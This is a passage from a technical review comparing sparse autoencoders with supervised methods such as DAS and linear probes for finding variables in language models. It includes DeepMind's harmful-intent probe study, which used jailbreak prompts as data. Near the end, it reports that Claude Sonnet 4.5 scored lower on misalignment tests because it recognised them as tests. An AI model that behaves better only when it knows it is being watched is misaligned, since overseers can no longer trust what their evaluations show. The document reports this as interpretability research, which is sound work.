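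Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear methods can find features that the model doesn't have, the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, and ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as real. The simpler method did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring. If the tanh, like the extra network, is used only in training, the finished method is an ordinary rotation. The improvement would then mean that the benchmark's DAS runs had missed better linear subspaces, and that the original scores understated the gap between dictionaries and supervised search.

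### Countries and continents in GPT-2 Small

An older test shows in more detail how an SAE can fail. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried to change the country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 Small identifies correctly, which makes 1,600 ordered pairs for each variable. As in MIB, they used labels to train a mask.

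The comparison included a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE trained by Joseph Bloom, and two end-to-end SAEs from Braun and colleagues. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the intended variable and one for preserving the other.

| Method | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Masked neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
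| TopK SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Standard SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| End-to-end SAE | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| End-to-end SAE, also matching later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Even a method that scores 72 may barely separate the two variables. In layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country, but only 12% to change the continent. Swapping nothing would preserve every country and would also give the right continent whenever the two cities share one. With the continent as the target, the neuron mask preserved the country 97% of the time and got the continent right 48% of the time. We would expect these figures from an intervention that usually does nothing. The TopK SAE had almost the same figures, 97% and 49%.

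The end-to-end SAEs did poorly, although their training objective takes the model's later layers into account. This is a rare direct comparison between end-to-end SAEs and DAS, and it doesn't support the hope that training an SAE to match the model's output is enough to separate the model's variables.

Poor reconstruction accounts for some of the failures. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, without any swap, and checked whether GPT-2 could still recall facts about cities. In layer 1, it retained 95% of them with the TopK SAE but only about half with the standard SAE. With the end-to-end SAE that also matches later layers, it retained at most 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the same SAE's accuracy of over 80% on countries in the swap test, so one of the measurements may be wrong. Poor reconstruction is not the only problem, because in layer 5 the model retained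 61% to 84% of the facts with the two end-to-end SAEs, yet their scores were lower still.

DAS's success shows that GPT-2 has separate linear subspaces for country and continent, as Chaudhary and Geiger point out. An SAE whose atoms spanned those subspaces could match DAS, so the shape of these representations doesn't rule out a good dictionary.

However, the DAS subspaces were large. In layer 1, the subspace for country covered about 76% of the activation's 768 dimensions, and the one for continent about 21%. The same 40 cities also appeared in training and testing, in different pairs. With two kinds of prompt, the cities produce around 80 distinct activations, few enough that a linear map could assign almost any value to each. Chaudhary and Geiger kept the test easy to give the SAEs their best chance, but this probably helped DAS more, since DAS has more parameters to fit. A test on unseen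 cities would better show whether DAS had found a general representation of continents.

### Rebuilding a DAS subspace from a few latents

A mask that fails to find good latents makes the dictionary gap look larger than it is. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* (2026) instead selects latents by causal sparse distillation. This method starts with a subspace found by DAS and searches a trained SAE for a small set of latents that, when swapped, have the same effect as swapping the subspace. The recovery score compares the IIA of those latents with the IIA of the original subspace.

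The paper first tests this on synthetic data, where the right latents are known. Some of the other latents are distractors that are correlated with the right ones. A version of the method with an L1 penalty found exactly the right latents. A learned mask like the one in MIB failed, and so did choosing latents by the difference in their average activation between two groups of inputs. Latents in a real dictionary are often correlated, so some of the SAE's deficit in MIB may be a selection gap.

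Recovery on Gemma and Qwen models varied with the choice of layer and dictionary. A companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, names two properties that predict it. One is the cosine between the DAS subspace and the subspace spanned by the most relevant atoms. The other is the stable rank of the SAE's decoder:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) ÷ σ₁²

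The σ's are the decoder's singular values in decreasing order. The stable rank is close to 1 if the atoms mostly share a single direction, and higher if they are spread over many. Together, the two properties predicted recovery in held-out cases with an R² of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. Model size alone had an R² of −2.00, so its total squared error was three times that of always guessing the average.

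Unsurprisingly, a subspace is easier to rebuild when the atoms already point close to it. The result is useful because researchers can calculate both properties before they search for latents. It also suggests that variables in larger models aren't reliably easier to express in SAE latents, and the method had only limited success in some layers of a 27-billion-parameter model.

A high recovery score can also be misleading, according to the diagnostic paper. For some of the city variables in RAVEL, random sets of latents recovered about as much as the selected ones. This may be because a swap that did nothing would get roughly 50% of the RAVEL answers right, since half of them should stay the same. If DAS scored 75% and recovery were the ratio of the two scores, this swap would have a recovery of 67%. In some multiple-choice cases, the selected latents did clearly better than random ones,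 which is better evidence that the dictionary contains something specific to the target variable.

### Choosing latents from their descriptions

The comparisons so far all use labels to choose latents. In practice, many researchers instead search a catalogue such as Neuronpedia, where a language model has described each latent based on the texts that activate it. This adds another way to choose the wrong latent, since a latent may respond to a concept without controlling it.

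*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests latents chosen in this way by steering. A researcher asks the model to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, and changes its activations to bring in a concept, such as baseball. A language model then gives the response a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: whether it is fluent, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

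score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero for any quality makes the whole score zero. An intervention therefore gets no credit for introducing the concept if the resulting text is nonsense.

In the original results, asking the model to include the concept worked best. Fine-tuning, for example with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, also did well. SAEs did much worse than both, and also did worse than simple supervised baselines.

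Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, attribute much of this weakness to how latents are selected. They find that few latents are good at both detecting a concept in the input and controlling whether it appears in the output. Selecting latents by descriptions of the texts that activate them tends to pick latents that detect the concept. They therefore discard latents with a low output score, which measures how strongly changing a latent promotes the tokens associated with it. This improved steering by a factor of two to three and made SAEs competitive with some supervised methods. The output score uses the model's predictions and no concept labels, so part of the gap caused by selection can be closed without supervision.

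### The rebuttal to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen used supervision to select latents. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and treated the users' tags as labels. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that a tag applied if this share was above a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.

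They considered only tags that appeared at least 50 times, removed latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairings. They tested these on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 with SAEs of about 131,000 latents. To steer, they fixed the chosen latent at a constant value and added back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but worse than prompting. Random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions performed about as poorly as in the original study, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a difference in the test set-up. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so latents chosen by how well they matched the tags usually influenced the model's output too. This is in slight tension with the finding that detection and control rarely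 occur in the same latent, although choosing only the best matches may explain the difference.

The comparison with LoRA is limited because Jørgensen and Hansen used the LoRA score from AxBench, which was for different concepts. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many Neuronpedia descriptions, so LoRA might have improved too if they had retrained it.

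They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent from 20 options, while AxBench used one strength for all latents. This is reasonable because latents differ in scale, and selecting the strength on some responses and measuring the score on others limits overfitting. But it gives the SAE a tuning step that the original comparison lacked, so the improvement doesn't come from better labels alone.

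The most important weakness for the question of matching is that Jørgensen and Hansen used the dictionary to help choose the concepts, by searching for the pairings in which a latent best matched a tag. A researcher with a particular target variable can't replace it with another that the SAE happens to represent well. The result shows that a dictionary can contain latents that control some concepts nearly as well as fine-tuning does, but not how often it contains a concept named beforehand.

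### Training the dictionary on the task

Some SAEs have come close to matching supervised features on a task whose variables were fixed in advance. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They used labels to build a supervised dictionary of the names and their positions, and compared it with SAEs trained on either the task's sentences or ordinary web text.

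The SAEs trained on the task's sentences came closer to the supervised dictionary than those trained on web text, and had interpretable latents for the task's variables. But the supervised features gave better control over the model's answers. Those features were built from labels, so the comparison doesn't show how close the SAEs would have come to DAS, which trains a subspace on the effects of swaps.

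Task data plausibly helps because it makes the target variable more common, but it didn't solve every problem. Makelov and colleagues describe feature occlusion, in which a concept that matters to the model's answer is obscured by another that has only a slightly larger effect on the activations.

### Concepts that occur together

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the concepts in a dataset are correlated. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could control how often particular values occurred together, for example by making most science sentences positive. They then trained linear probes and several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

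The score was the highest correlation between each concept and any latent, averaged over concepts. Probes did clearly better than SAEs until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. The sparse shift autoencoders of Joshi and colleagues were generally among the best unsupervised methods, and stayed stable even when two concepts were completely correlated. SAEs trained on this small set of concepts did only about as well as public SAEs trained on ordinary text. Task data therefore seems to help in some settings but not in others.

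The SAE's latents almost always contained the information about each concept, and simple classifiers using all the latents recovered the concepts nearly perfectly. Most latents responded mainly to one concept, but the classifiers typically needed about ten latents before their accuracy stopped improving. A researcher who chose only the best latent for each concept would therefore lose information that the dictionary contains, which is a selection gap.

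The steering results were less encouraging. Mueller, Lee and colleagues set the best latent for each concept value to five times its usual maximum, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure changes in every concept. They define selectivity as the change in the intended value divided by the total change in the values of all other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 for the three types of SAE in their main results, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect.

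The total includes seven to nine other values, so these scores are better than they may sound. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.5 means the intended value changed four times as much as the average unintended one. Some latents scored much higher, with the highest above 1.

The effect of steering two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects therefore came from individual latents, not from interactions between them. Each latent changed several concepts, even if it responded mainly to one concept in the input. A researcher can't rule out side effects by checking what activates a latent, or by checking that two latents work independently.

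These scores don't show that supervised directions would have fewer side effects, because the main steering results cover only SAEs. The very strong intervention may also produce activations that never occur naturally in the model. Since a concept was often spread over about ten latents, changing a well-chosen group might have worked better than changing a single latent.

### Can these experiments support a claim of principle?

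No number of failed SAEs can prove that every possible dictionary would fail. A low score applies to a particular model, layer, dictionary and selection method, and another random seed can give a dictionary with many different latents. But one dictionary that matched DAS on a variable, with suitable controls, would show that matching is possible for that variable.

Networks A and B already prove the narrower claim that an SAE's loss can't *guarantee* a direction for the target variable. Experiments can help show how often real language models resemble that example. If models rarely resembled it, we would expect dictionaries to improve on neurons for most variables. The SAEs in MIB did not, but poor optimisation or a poor selection step may be the reason.

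Improvement over time would be evidence that current technique is the problem. Chaudhary and Geiger note that the TopK SAE, which did best on reconstruction and sparsity in their test, also best separated country from continent, but it only did as well as neurons. These comparisons between SAEs and DAS all omit Matryoshka SAEs and several other newer designs, so they can't show how much of the dictionary gap better objectives would remove.

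We also can't estimate from these experiments what share of a model's variables a dictionary contains, because none of them sampled the variables at random. Mueller and colleagues chose variables for which they could write a causal model, which favors DAS. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their SAEs matched best, which favors dictionaries. The share of variables on which an SAE could match DAS may lie anywhere between what the two studies suggest.

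## The probe results and DeepMind's 2025 decision

Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope in 2024 and put much of that year's effort into SAEs. In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes on a practical task, and announced that the team would make SAE research a lower priority. Their experiment measured how well a few latents can detect a property. It did not test what happens when researchers swap part of an activation, so it bears only indirectly on whether dictionaries can match DAS.

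The team wanted to judge SAEs without a list of the model's true concepts, so they tested SAEs on a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability and compared them with the best simple alternative. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that is difficult today, or at least come close to existing methods.

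### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The usual tool is a dense probe, which is a linear probe trained directly on the activation. Because it can give weight to every number in the activation, it can learn spurious correlations, patterns that separate the two classes in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, in an early version of the team's data, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could do well by detecting question marks.

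A sparse probe instead uses only a few SAE latents. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have latents for them. A probe limited to a few latents should then use those and could include little else. The team expected dense probes to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar ones.

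### Detecting harmful intent

DeepMind's researchers used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Some prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to trick the model into complying with a harmful request. Others placed a harmful request inside an innocent task, such as counting its words, so the prompt as a whole was harmless. The unfamiliar test set used different sources, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

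| | Training set | Unfamiliar test set |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of requests that only seem harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-playing prompts and an optimised string of characters | Two other jailbreak prompts |
| Innocent tasks | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |
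| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The validation set was another 1,014 examples of the familiar kinds. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Dense probes scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The layer 20 activations therefore contain the information in a linearly readable form, and a few thousand labels are enough to find a direction that still works when the prompts change.

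The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set, so the dictionary apparently has no single latent for harmful intent as the labels define it. Poor generalisation cannot explain a failure on the training set, and poor selection is unlikely to, since a researcher can test the latents one at a time.

With about 20 latents, a sparse probe could fit the training set and did nearly as well on new prompts of the same kinds. Five latents were enough to close most of the gap to the dense probe. But the sparse probes lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts than the dense probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they chose the latents by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts or by a penalty on the probe's weights.

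The SAEs' training data explains some of the gap. The original Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations with the chat model, so they may have lacked latents for concepts that matter mainly in chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and retraining them from scratch on conversations did about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference. This should have helped if the SAEs had failed only because harmful prompts are rare in their training data, but the team warns that the measurements may be too noisy to show a small effect.

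The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes can use every active latent, so neither the limit on the number of latents nor the selection step can explain a lower score. The table shows how far their scores fell below those of probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training set | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
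| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on reconstructions misranks about one pair in 20 or 25 on the unfamiliar prompts, compared with about one in 1,000 for the dense probe. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. That is plausible, but the probe was trained only on familiar prompts. The reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts may still contain the information along a direction that this training did not identify. Training another probe on some of the unfamiliar reconstructions would help show whether they do.

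The team considered several reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case a sparse probe would perform poorly even with a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them. It may also represent spurious and relevant patterns equally well, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the relevant ones. The team regards the first explanation as a fundamental problem, while better training might fix imprecise or missing concepts. They suspect a mixture of causes, so the experiment does not show whether supervised methods have an inherent advantage.

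### The same test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse probes on 113 classification tasks, including recognising the names of basketball players, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and guessing whether a headline made the front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Two members of DeepMind's team, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

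They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the results. This avoids crediting SAEs for wins that nobody could have predicted without seeing the test data.

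With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training data was scarce or unbalanced, conditions that might have favoured sparse probes. They did no better than logistic regression when the researchers flipped some of the training labels.

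Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the prompts in eight tasks, for example by translating them, and found that logistic regression usually performed better on the changed prompts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a probe that learns which tokens to focus on to the baselines, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

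They also compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on a layer of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that improved objectives won't soon close the gap, at least for detection.

### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It would keep SAEs as one of its tools and continue its interpretability work. The team planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to be deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to SAE research if someone made significant progress on the main problems.

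The probe results alone did not justify this decision. The team also cited the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the poor steering results in AxBench, a failed attempt to use SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and known faults such as feature absorption. The shortage of successes concerned the team most, because if SAEs were a major advance in interpretability, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team speculated that the field was investing too much in SAEs.

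The DeepMind team did not claim that unsupervised dictionaries must fail. They cautioned that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues" and avoided confident predictions about future SAEs. They recommended that researchers spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding particular faults, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example.

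### Would a perfect dictionary have done better?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed the team's reading of the probe experiment in an exchange on X, which he copied into the post's comments. He expects that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so a negative result may not be due to a flaw in SAEs.

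A simple example supports him. Suppose a perfect dictionary has latents for 100 independent clues to harmful intent, and each clue appears in 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones. A sparse probe counts 20 of the clues and a dense probe counts all 100. Both have an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Now suppose a new jailbreak hides three quarters of the clues, including 15 of the sparse probe's 20, so that they are no more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones.

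| Probe | Familiar prompts | Prompts with the new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clues | 1.000 | 0.88 |
| 100 clues | 1.000 | 0.996 |

The sparse probe does worse because it has only five useful clues left, while the dense probe has 25. This result resembles what Smith and colleagues found, even though nothing is wrong with the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give sparse probes only a mild advantage.

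But this argument can't explain the loss on reconstructions. A perfect dictionary would reconstruct every activation exactly, so a probe on the reconstruction would do as well as one on the original. The loss is therefore better evidence of a fault in the SAEs than the comparison of sparse and dense probes, although the effect is smaller.

Nanda, who leads the team, replied to Marks that the evidence as a whole had changed his mind. He would have been content with SAE probes that were slightly worse. He took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not really one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad. The example with 100 clues fits the first explanation, since its model has no single direction for harmful intent.

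Marks thinks it would be fairer to let researchers use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He did this in earlier work with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Removing latents that seemed to represent gender reduced the bias without requiring data labelled by gender. But he acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than he had thought.

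### From detection to interventions

A linear probe can find a direction that detects harmful intent but that the model doesn't use. The team kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied, so a latent that tracked whether the model was about to refuse would get the successful jailbreaks wrong. DAS would look for that latent's direction if the target variable were the decision to refuse. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues suggested testing SAEs on predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, which would be closer to what DAS measures.

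A latent's failure as a probe can also show that it would fail in an intervention. If only one of two French prompts mentions a living room, the latent for the English phrase is still inactive on both. Swapping its value between them therefore could not transfer the concept, even if the model represents living rooms the same way in both languages. Similarly, if no single latent separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, swapping a single latent cannot reliably transfer harmful intent.

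Success at detection is much weaker evidence, because swapping a sparse probe's 20 latents might change the prompt's topic along with its intent. The sparse probe's failure on unfamiliar prompts also doesn't show that its latents would fail in a swap, because the failure may come from the probe's learned weights, which a swap doesn't use.

A fixed set of latents must detect the target variable to match DAS, but detecting it is not sufficient. The probe studies can therefore rule out some candidates, especially single latents, but neither includes DAS or measures interchange intervention accuracy. The comparisons in MIB are more direct evidence on whether a dictionary can match DAS.

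### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

At the start of December 2025, DeepMind's team described a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on tasks that give quick feedback and relate to a concrete safety goal. The team used SAEs as one of its main examples of why it had changed. It had steadily reduced their reconstruction error, but could not tell what a lower error would allow anyone to do. It felt it had learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

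The team also discussed a case from Anthropic. In alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the researchers found the direction by comparing activations on test-like prompts with those on prompts from a real user. This is a very simple supervised method, since someone has to label the prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

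*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also explained the March decision more clearly than before. It described SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but said that a researcher who knows what to look for should build a dataset for it. The team had made SAEs a lower priority because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, though it did not think they were useless.

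One commenter objected that choosing research by its expected usefulness steers people away from fundamental discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The team partly agreed, reported disagreement among its members, and said that some of the field should keep doing basic research. One such basic question is whether a better dictionary could match supervised search, and a laboratory can reasonably stop working on that question before answering it.

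### Dictionaries as tools for discovery

In their paper *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains both the failures and the successes of SAEs. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept beforehand and the method has to detect or change it. In discovery, the researcher is trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline without knowing that the answer is surprise, even though surprise is a familiar idea.

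Part of their explanation for the failures is that a reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activation does. This is correct but incomplete. The encoder is nonlinear, so it can also make some information easier for a linear classifier to read, as in the earlier example of two concepts stored in one number. On harmful intent, the lost information made little difference until the prompts changed.

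One of their successes concerns headlines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from simply prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The dictionary was learned without supervision, but the selection step used the engagement data as labels.

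Another success is closer to finding variables inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues used a method similar to SAEs to study how a language model adds 36 and 59. They found one latent for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50, which together lead to 95. A researcher who expected the model to add the way children learn at school would have searched for a carry. This may help explain the poor results on the carry in MIB, although the models differ. A researcher could test this explanation by using DAS on the models in MIB.

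A bad dictionary also matters less for discovery. An "animal" latent that misses dogs would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest that animals matter. Peng and colleagues point out that the researcher can then label the data directly and check the idea without the SAE. This check catches false leads but can't reveal concepts the dictionary lacks altogether, so a dictionary used for discovery still has to be reasonably complete.

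Simple methods can sometimes make the same discoveries as SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. But an ordinary logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. Smith and colleagues used an SAE to find the question marks in their data, and thought they might never have noticed them using linear probes alone. They accept that looking at the texts that most activate an ordinary probe might have been enough. One potential advantage of latents is that they can separate patterns that a single probe mixes together.

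Recent uses of SAEs mostly fit this picture. In a 2026 conference paper, Peng and colleagues describe studies that use SAEs to find differences between versions of a model, unexpected preferences in the human ratings used for training, and features of proteins that predict their stability. Smith and Nanda helped write a December 2025 toolkit that uses SAEs to analyse text data. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores unusual behaviour with features, probes and steering, and audited Claude Opus 4.5 before its release.

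DeepMind has also continued to produce dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released that December, provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. For the project, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say the release responds to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study models' internal processes. All six authors had contributed to the March report.

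The new SAEs use Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind says fixes some of the flaws in the original set. They came out after both probe studies, so those results don't show how well the new SAEs would detect harmful intent. On its *Gemma Scope* page, as of July 2026, Google DeepMind recommended SAEs for inspecting individual layers and tracing the source of problems such as hallucination and bias, and transcoders for behaviour that takes several steps, such as a jailbreak.
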